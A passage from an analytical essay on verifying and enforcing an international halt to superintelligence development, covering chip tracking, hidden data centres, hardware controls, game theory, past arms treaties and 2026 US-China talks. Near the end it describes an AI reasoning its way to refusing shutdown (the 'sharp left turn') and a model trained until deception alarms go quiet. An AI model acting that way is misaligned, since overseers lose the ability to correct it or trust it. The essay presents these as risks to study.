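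A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, and satellites can usually spot it because its large cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use cooling units like those on hotels and hospitals, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The 10,000-chip threshold comes from one analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government works to conceal them.

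Sales records help, because a chip has a buyer even if its location is secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than trying to spot rogue data centres. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even if inspectors found 98.5% of chips, as Plan A expects, they would miss about 300,000 of today's stock.

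Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China by 2025. Scher and colleagues propose investigating the black market, posing as buyers and sellers, and paying people to hand in chips. These methods should work against companies and criminals, but much less well against a government that controls its own police.

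At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 10,000 hidden chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. In a year they could perform about 10²⁶, roughly six times the estimate for GPT-4. Inspectors therefore could not guarantee that a determined government would stay below the limit. They would have a much better chance of preventing a secret project as large as those of the leading companies, which use sites of more than 100,000 chips.

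The problem of hidden chips should shrink over time if inspectors can keep new chips from going missing. Data centres typically replace AI chips after a few years, and a secret project could not easily replace its own. But better algorithms would let it do more with the chips it had left, so controls on chips and controls on research depend on each other.

### Policing research

Research is harder to monitor than chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can have an important idea. Scher and colleagues answer that few people can do the most advanced work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview these people, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. An unapproved technique in a monitored training run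 would also be evidence of banned research.

Governments have controlled dangerous knowledge before. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would be less tempted to help other countries build bombs. An AI treaty could likewise offer AI researchers other work.

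But AI expertise has already spread much further. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a small project using ordinary hardware might escape notice, particularly if it tried a completely different approach to AI. The ban would still slow the field, since most researchers want legal jobs and need to publish, and their employers need large computers to test ideas. It could plausibly stop the large, open research programmes behind most recent progress, but it seems unable to stop all research.

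AI systems could also do the research themselves. The draft leaves existing models in use because, in August 2025, it was not clear that they could contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have improved since. Once a model can do valuable AI research, inspectors have to check how people use it as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues say this would be more invasive and might become impossible, so delay makes their plan harder to enforce even if the number of chips stays the same.

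### What inspectors could use today

Plans for a halt often mention chips that count their own operations or shut down when a licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 such mechanisms by how close they were to working, and the table lists some of them.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available | Visits to data centres; cloud companies' billing records; export controls; rough monitoring of electricity use |
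| Needs engineering | A register of chips; software that checks where a chip is |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters inside chips; cryptographic proof of what a training run did; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Locks that require several governments to approve a training run |

The location software would time how long a chip takes to answer messages from trusted computers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Setting up and running the system for several years might cost less than $1 million. Counters inside chips would take much longer than the location software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough chips had them. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could instead add controls to existing chips within a year or two of finishing the design.

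Some methods work less well against operators who try to cheat. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's electricity use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Slow cables may also become less effective at restricting training as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. This supports the Harris brothers' view that nobody could yet verify a deal with confidence, but only if governments want to keep using their chips freely. Inspectors can already confirm that a data centre's power is off, so a government that wanted a halt badly enough could start without the missing tools. Those tools would let a large AI industry keep operating during a halt, at lower cost and with fewer foreigners inside sensitive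 buildings.

### Chips and nuclear material

The closest working model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes are not diverting material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 facilities, using inspectors, about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Chips would suit this approach in one respect, because they are extremely hard to make. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, whereas Iran enriched uranium at undeclared sites. China's growing chip industry weakens this bottleneck, but its factories are large and easy to find.

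In other ways, chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. Inspectors can find radioactive traces of uranium and plutonium after someone has moved them, but chips leave no such trace, and millions of them are in ordinary businesses. Physics roughly fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the number of chips needed to train a given AI model keeps falling. Anyone who finishes training a model can copy it in minutes, so inspectors who find the data centre a week later may be too late.

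### An open break

Inspections can expose a secret project, but they can't stop a government that expels the inspectors. Under the draft, that government would still have its data centres. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in seven hours. Superintelligence would presumably take much longer, but other countries might have only weeks or months to respond.

There would be far more time to respond to a violation if members destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose AI services already in use, and because they thought monitoring would be good enough. They also mention less drastic precautions left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the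 other's chips, or keep their most important data centres in third countries that would seize them after a violation.

The switches would need years of research, and few governments would want a rival to control one. Moving data centres abroad needs no new technology, but the host countries would have to be willing to defy a great power. Destroying the chips is technically the simplest of these measures, but it would be the hardest to reverse if alignment turned out to be easier than MIRI expects.

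## Would rival governments agree to stop, and keep their word?

Inspectors and threats of force would only matter if the United States and China both wanted a halt. Each would be giving up a technology it expects to bring wealth and military power, and trusting its main rival to do the same. How willing each government is depends on what it thinks it could win by continuing, how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is, and how sure it is that the other side would stop.

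### A game with two countries

Suppose two rival countries must each choose whether to build superintelligence. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 5 (the numbers here are invented). A country that builds alone gets 10 if the AI is safe, because it then dominates the world, and −100 if the AI kills everyone.

If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, building alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. That is more than the 5 from a mutual halt only if *p* is below 5/110, or about 4.5%. A leader who puts the danger at 2% would therefore rather build alone, while one who puts it at 20% would prefer the halt, even if they cared only about their own country.

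But the rival may build anyway. Suppose a country that stops while its rival builds gets 0 if the AI is safe and −100 if it isn't. If both build, each has an even chance of winning the race, so each expects 5 if the AI is safe and −100 if it isn't. Suppose also that the danger is the same whether one country builds or both do. A leader who puts the danger at 20% then faces these expected payoffs:

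| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 5 | −20 |
| This country builds | −12 | −16 |

A country should stop if its rival stops, but build if its rival builds, because stopping alone prevents nothing and gives up the chance of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, and who chase hares instead if they expect the others to leave.

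If the danger is 2%, building becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival stops, a country gets 7.8 by building and 5 by stopping. If the rival builds, it gets 2.9 by building and −2 by stopping. Yet both countries would be better off if both stopped, since each would get 5 instead of 2.9. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is much harder to escape because each side wants to cheat even when it is sure the other will not.

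Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued in a 2026 essay that people are too quick to assume the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it wins the race, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither races. The country lowers the risk by ten points if it beats a rival that is racing, but raises it by forty points if it races while the rival is going slowly. Pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling, because a government that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race too, and by racing it gives the rival the same reason.

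A promise to stop is only worth keeping if the rival is likely enough to keep its own. With the payoffs above, a leader should keep the promise if their confidence in the rival is higher than (1 − *p*)/21*p*:

| Leader's estimate of the danger | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | No amount is enough |
| 6% | 75% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 5% |

Good inspections therefore matter most to leaders who are moderately worried. A leader who puts the danger at 3% won't stop however good the inspections are, and one who puts it at 50% hardly needs them. Inspections also make cheating less rewarding, since a country that discovers a secret project quickly can restart its own before the cheater wins. The game leaves out this effect because each country chooses only once.

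The thresholds depend heavily on how much a leader values dominance. If a leader valued it at 50 instead of 10, building alone would be better than a mutual stop at any danger below 30%. Such a leader could accept Hinton's estimate of 10–20% and still refuse a perfectly verified halt. But a race may be more dangerous than a single project. If joining the race raised the danger from 20% to more than about 24%, a country would do better to stop even while its rival kept building.

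### What leaders think they would win

Yudkowsky takes the control of nuclear weapons as his model. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither expected to benefit from a nuclear war. He wants leaders to see superintelligence the same way.

One critic agrees with Yudkowsky that attacking AI researchers would be wrong and useless, but thinks international law cannot prevent extinction either. During the Cold War, a leader who considered a nuclear first strike knew the other side could still retaliate. A leader thinking about superintelligence may see a chance to win so completely that nobody could retaliate. The critic suspects this is a mistake, because a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill the winner too. But leaders act on what they believe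 they could gain or lose, even when they are wrong.

The critic is right about this, and it makes campaigning harder than it looks. One reader of the exchange noticed that people outside Silicon Valley readily accept that machines vastly smarter than humans would threaten extinction, but don't believe anyone will build them. Mass unemployment might convince them, but it would also convince them that the rewards of building such machines were real. A president could easily come to believe in the rewards before the danger, and would then want to race harder.

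The critic also thinks leaders are unlikely to be convinced while scientists disagree. Hundreds of eminent people have called AI an extinction risk, but many others reject the idea. The critic compares this to the early debate about climate change. Most countries did little even after the evidence accumulated, and with AI, conclusive evidence might arrive too late to help.

Readers gave two good answers. First, most climate scientists do not expect climate change to cause human extinction, so governments' slow response to it is weak evidence of how they would respond to something they thought would kill everyone. Second, governments can reach a political consensus before scientists agree, since national security officials are used to acting on threats that experts dispute. In the game, a leader only has to put the danger above 4.5% to prefer a mutual halt, and a president who heard that experts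 were evenly split might well do so. But presidents can choose which experts to listen to, and AI companies will readily supply optimistic ones.

The Cold War nuclear talks also had support from people who wanted to spend less, because limiting nuclear weapons saves a government the cost of building and maintaining them. A halt to AI would have few such allies, because it would mean giving up an industry that investors expect to be enormously profitable.

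Frightened governments sometimes make huge sacrifices. Carlsmith repeats an example from Yudkowsky and Soares: in the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The Allies included the United States and the Soviet Union, which deeply distrusted each other. But they were fighting an enemy whose armies everyone could see, and their alliance broke down soon after that enemy surrendered.

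### Whether anyone would carry out the threats

Yudkowsky wants the force behind his law to be predictable and avoidable, just as people who pay their taxes know the police won't come. He imagines North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building a secret data centre. He thinks the United States and China should then say that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk.

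He wants governments to state such threats plainly because vague ones have led to wars. On one account of 1939, Hitler read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as a sign that it would not fight for Poland. Saddam Hussein is thought to have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

The critic replies that nobody would believe the threats. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. North Korea signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built a bomb. In the critic's view, powerful governments now tend to announce the strongest possible commitment, retreat part of the way and declare success. An AI treaty would require them to follow through repeatedly, sometimes against countries with nuclear weapons.

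Russia's invasion of Ukraine is weaker evidence against an AI agreement than it seems. The 1994 Budapest Memorandum obliged Russia to respect Ukraine's borders but did not oblige anyone to defend them, so the invasion shows how little a promise protects a country without enforcement. Other governments have still sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, even though they don't see the war as a threat to humanity's survival.

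North Korea's case can also support Yudkowsky. The country held its first nuclear test 21 years after signing the treaty, and a delay that long would be a considerable success for a halt meant to last a few decades. But North Korea was poor and had to learn how to make the material for a bomb. A country that already had a large stock of AI chips could move much faster.

Threats are most credible when the government making them fears doing nothing more than it fears carrying them out. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to convince everyone that they fear superintelligence more than they fear using military force. They could only do this if it were true, so even better enforcement would depend on leaders being frightened. Better enforcement also wouldn't help much against the United States or China, since neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war.

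### What past bans show

Human cloning fits Anders Sandberg's rule that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. The United Nations has only a non-binding declaration against it, and some countries have no law on it. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. Restraint has lasted without inspectors because few parents want a cloned baby and no government expects to gain power over another by cloning people.

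Ozone-depleting gases fit the rule less well, because people wanted refrigerators and spray cans, though substitutes for the gases existed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. When someone began producing a banned gas again after about 2012, scientists detected it in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

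A halt could copy part of this. Specialised AI for medicine or engineering might provide some of the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence, but not military dominance. The trade restrictions are easier to copy. Yudkowsky reports that some people proposing a national ban on new data centres added a limit on exporting chips to countries without similar rules after he pointed out that an AI built abroad could kill Americans just as easily.

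A treaty bans chemical weapons, and inspectors check that countries comply. By 2023 the countries that had declared stockpiles had destroyed all of them, more than 70,000 tonnes. Armies had little use for chemical weapons against each other, but Syria's government found them useful against rebels and civilians, and it used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after joining the treaty. The United States then fired missiles at a Syrian airbase. The ban survived because a violation in one country did not make other countries want to rearm.

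The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying case. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the convention came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union had helped to create it, but secretly kept a huge programme going until the early 1990s, employing tens of thousands of people. For most of that time Western intelligence agencies did not know how large the programme was, and defectors eventually exposed it. The rule about unwanted things correctly predicts that the treaty would be easy to sign, but not that one of the signatories would still want the weapons.

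Scher and colleagues' draft provides for inspectors, and a superintelligence project would be harder to hide than a laboratory that grows bacteria. But a hidden superintelligence project might need only one or two years to change the balance of power, which the Soviet bioweapons program didn't do in more than fifteen years of deception.

Nuclear weapons are the main evidence that governments can limit something they badly want. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today. Superpowers protected or pressured several countries that could have built them, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that agreed not to build them. An AI treaty could similarly offer access to safe AI systems, though that would be poor compensation for the leading countries, which would have the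 most to give up.

A closer parallel is the treaty on missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Each wanted to be able to shoot down the other's missiles, but they agreed to keep their defences very small because each expected the other to answer better defences with more missiles. Both could check compliance by satellite, and the agreement lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew.

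Even the agreement on missile defences was easier than a halt would be, because the defences of the day were expensive and unreliable, so neither side gave up much. Still, it suggests a better rule, which is that rivals can ban something they want if they fear the other side's response and can see whether the other side is cheating. Governments can partly see who has AI chips, as they could see missile defences, but they do not fear superintelligence as much as they fear nuclear war.

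### When only the honest stop

Yudkowsky's critic thinks a treaty that gained two years could be worse than no treaty, because democracies and careful companies would obey it while dictators would cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, would stop its research, which President Putin would welcome. The critic would rather be killed quickly by a misaligned AI than live under a superintelligence that obeyed a dictator, and thinks a bad treaty would make the second outcome more likely.

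A reader replied with a hypothetical treaty that raises the chance of that kind of tyranny by one percentage point but lowers the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by five. That treaty is worth having unless the tyranny would be more than five times as bad as the catastrophe. Some people think it would be, because a government with a superintelligence might never fall and could cause enormous suffering. The critic's argument therefore needs an estimate of how much a treaty would help cheaters, which the critic doesn't provide.

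The cheats would have to catch up with much less equipment. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leaders paused completely, a project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects this progress to slow during a halt because fewer people would be working on it, with fewer chips, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

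If Carlsmith is right, a treaty that some governments break is still worth having, as long as people use those few years well. It becomes dangerous if the other governments keep obeying it after the cheats have started to catch up, so they need to know how far behind the cheats still are. The critic's objection is much stronger against a country that stops alone, because that country could lose its lead within months.

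Carlsmith supports restraint but shares some of the critic's worry. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that a halt could help authoritarian governments. He is even more concerned that an organisation strong enough to stop AI everywhere could also abuse its power, especially if one country enforced the halt with its own advanced AI. Monitoring for secret research could require very intrusive surveillance. Governments could reduce these dangers by dividing authority between independent bodies or giving their powers an expiry date, but these measures might make the halt easier to break.

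He also identifies a problem with restarting. When an American company wants to show that a new system is safe, it can disclose its secrets to an American regulator that doesn't compete with it. An international regulator would employ people from rival countries, so the US government would have to assume that anything it disclosed would reach the Chinese government, and perhaps a secret Chinese project. A total shutdown avoids this problem while it lasts, but governments would have no trusted way to end the shutdown. The leading country might then refuse to join, because it would have to either stop indefinitely or give away the secrets that put it ahead.

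Delay has drawbacks as well. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. Carlsmith also supposes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. He calculates that even if a safe superintelligence ended both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks researchers could easily make that much progress each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

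His arithmetic supports a halt that governments review regularly. It gives less support to one that lasts until scientists agree the problem is solved, because waiting for the last small reductions in risk could lead to more deaths than it prevents. People who give great weight to future generations would wait longer, because they care much more about the risk to civilisation than about present deaths.

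### Is it really so hard to coordinate?

In 2026, someone who found the usual talk of arms races too vague asked what exactly made it difficult to agree to a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei have all warned that AI could be disastrous for humanity. They are rich, clever and good at getting their way. If they decided together to pause, they could presumably persuade most of the other people they needed and work out how to enforce the agreement. They would also need Xi Jinping, but he doesn't want to die either, and nobody has shown that he can't be persuaded.

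This challenge is useful because it separates the problem of organising a pause from that of wanting one. Verification is difficult, but these men have overcome difficult technical problems before, and they haven't made a comparable effort on this one.

The power of AI company leaders depends largely on investors, who support them because they expect progress. Yudkowsky thinks that if Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies. Musk has more control over his company but still needs money from people who expect it to grow. A joint announcement by several leaders would be harder to ignore than one resignation, since investors would have fewer other companies to fund, but anyone who wanted to continue could still use the chips and hire the researchers.

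The company heads also distrust one another. Someone who thinks his own methods are fairly safe and a rival's are reckless may feel obliged to win, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries. Ambition could also lead them to race. For example, two companies might be able to either share control of the future equally or race, which would give each a 49% chance of controlling everything and leave a 2% chance of destroying the world. Racing gives each a slightly smaller expected share, but someone who values total control well over twice as much as half control might still choose it.

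A law would help company leaders whose power depends on shareholders, since shareholders can't punish a company for obeying a rule that also binds its competitors. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about such laws within a country, and even more pessimistic about international ones. One person who replied to Yudkowsky's critic thought the international problem was secondary. They argued that a few Americans are far ahead and want to stay there, and that there will be no treaty until that changes.

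### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI far more in 2026 than in earlier years. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to begin a new round of AI safety talks. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials supported the talks partly because Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses. A government can want that information without trusting the other side.

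At the White House in September, Trump and Xi approved a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" was Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the title did not mean the two men planned to discuss the machines that MIRI fears. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At the time, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

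It is unclear whether that exchange took place as a separate meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session. Two days before they met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow a warning.

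Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human being involved. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the idea was partly old, because President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

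Both countries could keep this promise while racing to build superintelligence, because it limits how armies use AI, not what companies build. The warning channel is more relevant to a halt. In Kokotajlo's tabletop games, players usually cooperated only after an incident, and usually too late. Officials who already knew whom to call and had agreed on what counted as an emergency might save days or weeks.

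Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that superintelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". This was a real change from September, but he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also promised to stop American companies from building data centres abroad, which would rule out keeping the most important ones in neutral countries as security for a treaty.

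Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins." Yudkowsky's critic thought this perception would prevent a treaty, one that Trump would have to sign. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he called for care.

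American policy follows the same logic. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

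A country with a large lead may prefer racing to a mutual halt. Suppose the United States expects an 80% chance of winning the race instead of 50%, and Trump puts the danger at 2%. Racing is then worth about 5.8 to the United States, more than the 5 it would get from a mutual halt, so it would refuse to stop even if it trusted China completely. China, with a 20% chance of winning, would get roughly zero from the race and would much prefer the halt. If Trump put the danger at 3%, racing would be worth slightly less than 5 to the United States, and he would prefer the halt too. A small change in his estimate of the danger could therefore matter more than years of work on inspections.

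China might still reject a freeze proposed by the United States, because it would leave American companies permanently ahead. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its advantage. The same article rejects three-way nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia as unfair, because China has far fewer warheads. Chinese officials could make the same objection to a halt on AI, and might demand an end to the chip restrictions in return for joining. American officials would then have to give up the restrictions they rely on to stay ahead if the halt failed.

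Opinion in the United States is moving towards restraint, but not clearly towards a halt. The midterm voters who opposed data centres mostly had local reasons, and Amodei wants the industry to slow down, not stop. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA, but hoped they would build technology that gave people more autonomy. Warnings from inside the industry may raise a president's estimate of the danger, but none of these people was asking him for the treaty that MIRI wants.

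A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Shortly beforehand, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was open to bargaining. The two armed forces had held talks in November on communicating in a crisis and avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. They were trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Neither side wants an accidental collision, and both would give up almost nothing by agreeing to avoid one. They would have to give up far more to halt AI development, and they would have to negotiate the halt through many of the same officials.

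## Is it inconsistent to doubt alignment and trust governance?

The two beliefs are not strictly inconsistent, because researchers could fail to align a superintelligence in time while governments stopped anyone from building one. Critics who call the combination inconsistent usually make the weaker claim that the pessimist's reasons for doubting alignment are also reasons to doubt a treaty, or that the pessimist judges the two plans by different standards.

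The answer depends largely on what "trusting governance" means. MIRI considers its own political plan unlikely to succeed, so showing that a treaty is unlikely does not show that MIRI's position is inconsistent. A critic would have to show that a halt cannot be achieved or enforced, using reasons the pessimist already accepts.

### The same careless people

One version of the charge traces both failures to a common cause:

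1. Nobody will solve alignment in time, because the people building AI are careless and competitive.
2. A treaty would depend on people with the same faults.
3. Careless, competitive people do not agree to demanding treaties and keep them.
4. So anyone who expects alignment to fail should expect a treaty to fail too.

No well-known critic seems to have published this argument in full. It appears in forum comments, sometimes from people who are pessimistic about both alignment and governments. One of them examined the American system of government the way a security engineer examines software, and concluded that it was badly designed and probably easy to topple.

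The premise that alignment is very hard fits some pessimists' views much better than others'. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares wrote that it was "flatly false" that he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He considered it a fairly normal scientific problem, but a trickier one because people would probably have to master it before they had much experience with general AI. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the hard parts, and he didn't expect most people to see the need until it was too late.

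The hard part of alignment that worried Soares most is what he calls the "sharp left turn". An AI trained in many different settings keeps learning the same general ways to reason, because good reasoning works everywhere, but nothing comparable keeps moving its goals towards the ones its trainers want. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play, and to answer moral questions correctly. This works until the AI can master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. It still reasons well there, but it is no longer willing to let people switch it off, because a system that plans well can achieve more of almost any goal by staying on. Soares despaired largely because of what researchers choose to work on, and a critic can fairly ask why politicians would choose better. He could reply that researchers must understand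 the sharp left turn in detail to prevent it, while a politician only has to believe that something terrible might happen. But in a footnote he also predicted that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected had already arrived. If he was right, governments won't get the warning that would make them act. The bills that followed the incidents of 2026 suggest that he was too gloomy about this, at least about some politicians.

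A forum exchange about lie detection shows how carelessness could make a solvable problem fatal. One participant thought developers could probably build AI systems that couldn't deceive them, partly because researchers can inspect a model's inner workings for signs of deception. The other imagined a company that spends 1% to 10% of its resources on safety and finds its deception alarms going off constantly. The company keeps using the model and tries different training methods until the alarms stop, which leaves the model no more honest and the alarms useless. Anyone who expects alignment to fail this way expects managers to ignore inconvenient warnings, and governments could likewise ignore warnings from their treaty inspectors.

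The charge of inconsistency is much weaker against someone who thinks alignment is hard because of the problem itself, not because researchers are careless. Yampolskiy thinks that no researcher, however careful, could guarantee control of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky gives examples of space probes that were lost even though very careful engineers built them. Neither argument implies anything about whether diplomats can agree on a limit for chips.

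Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is careful enough to handle AI well. A careful world has a 30% chance of agreeing to a halt and a careless world has a 5% chance, so the overall chance is 17.5%. Then alignment research goes badly. If this happens in 80% of careless worlds but only 20% of careful ones, the probability that our world is careless rises to 80%, and the chance of a halt falls to 10%. But if alignment is so hard that research goes badly in 90% of careless worlds and 80% of careful ones, the probability that our world is careless rises only to about 53%, and the chance of a halt falls only to about 17%.

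Yudkowsky has always been pessimistic both about how hard alignment is and about how sensibly people will behave. He should therefore lower his estimate of the chance of a treaty somewhat, though how far depends on how much of his pessimism would remain if everyone behaved sensibly.

Even careless, competitive people may stick to demanding agreements, because competitors who don't trust each other to hold back often want a rule that binds everyone. Fishing crews that would otherwise overfish may still support a quota. *Quick Thoughts on A.I. Governance* makes a similar point about two of the worries behind Yudkowsky's pessimism, that there is too little time and that nobody has a way to put alignment researchers' progress into practice. The essay classes both as governance problems and argues that promising ways to tackle them are far easier to imagine than promising alignment research. AI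 companies race partly because each expects another to go ahead anyway, and a rule could change that expectation. But somebody still has to pass the rule, and governments are themselves competing over AI.

### Two standards of proof

A critic can also leave human nature out of it and object to how pessimists weigh the two plans:

1. Pessimists dismiss an alignment plan once they can describe a plausible way for it to fail.
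2. They support a treaty once they can describe a plausible way for it to work.
3. Both plans are untried and uncertain, so a fair judge would put them to the same test.
4. By any single test, a treaty looks no better than alignment research.

This charge, too, seems to appear only in forum threads, and it is seldom made explicitly. In one thread about whether frightening demonstrations of AI would move governments, a researcher asked exactly how a demonstration would lead to a joint ban, when governments had not even banned gain-of-function research. Another participant replied that this was a strange thing to demand, because after the bombing of Hiroshima nobody could have explained exactly how governments would avoid a nuclear war, and some of the smartest people of the time had explicit models that turned out to be wrong. The participant thought the United States would have started a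 nuclear war itself if it had followed the advice of the mathematician John von Neumann.

Anyone who demands a detailed mechanism from alignment researchers but dismisses the same demand about treaties is applying a double standard. Governments do sometimes succeed in ways that nobody predicted, but an alignment optimist can say the same about researchers, and pessimists rarely accept that argument.

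MIRI's technical staff mostly avoid this inconsistency. Scher and colleagues discuss many ways their own treaty could fail, and concede that governments could misuse parts of it, including the centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, for authoritarian ends.

MIRI has been much less strict with its predictions about politicians. Its 2024 plan assumed that legislators would pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood the danger. If an alignment researcher claimed that a model would behave well if and only if it understood its instructions, MIRI would ask for evidence. The double standard is therefore easier to find in arguments that a halt can be achieved than in arguments that it can be enforced.

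A test should also be stricter where failure would do more harm, so the two plans probably shouldn't face the same one. If developers switch on a superintelligence that they wrongly believe to be aligned, nobody gets another chance. If treaty negotiations fail, the world has lost some time and returns to the race it was already in. It therefore makes sense to look for ways an alignment method could fail before relying on it, but to start negotiating a treaty once someone can explain how it could work.

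This rule, if applied fairly, also helps alignment research. A failed research project wastes some money and a few careers, so researchers only need a plausible way to succeed before they start. A treaty needs to pass the strict test once people rely on it to keep them alive. Trying a plan requires less confidence than depending on it, so a pessimist can want people to try both plans while trusting neither.

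One commenter suspected that some campaigners think alignment is hopeless because the belief is politically convenient. If nobody can control a superintelligence, every country has the same reason to stop, and campaigners can avoid the divisive question of whose values an aligned superintelligence should serve. The commenter offered no real evidence of this motive and admitted that the campaigners might be right. The explanation fits MIRI badly, because MIRI's leaders despaired of alignment well before they had much hope in governments.

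### What governments have reason to do

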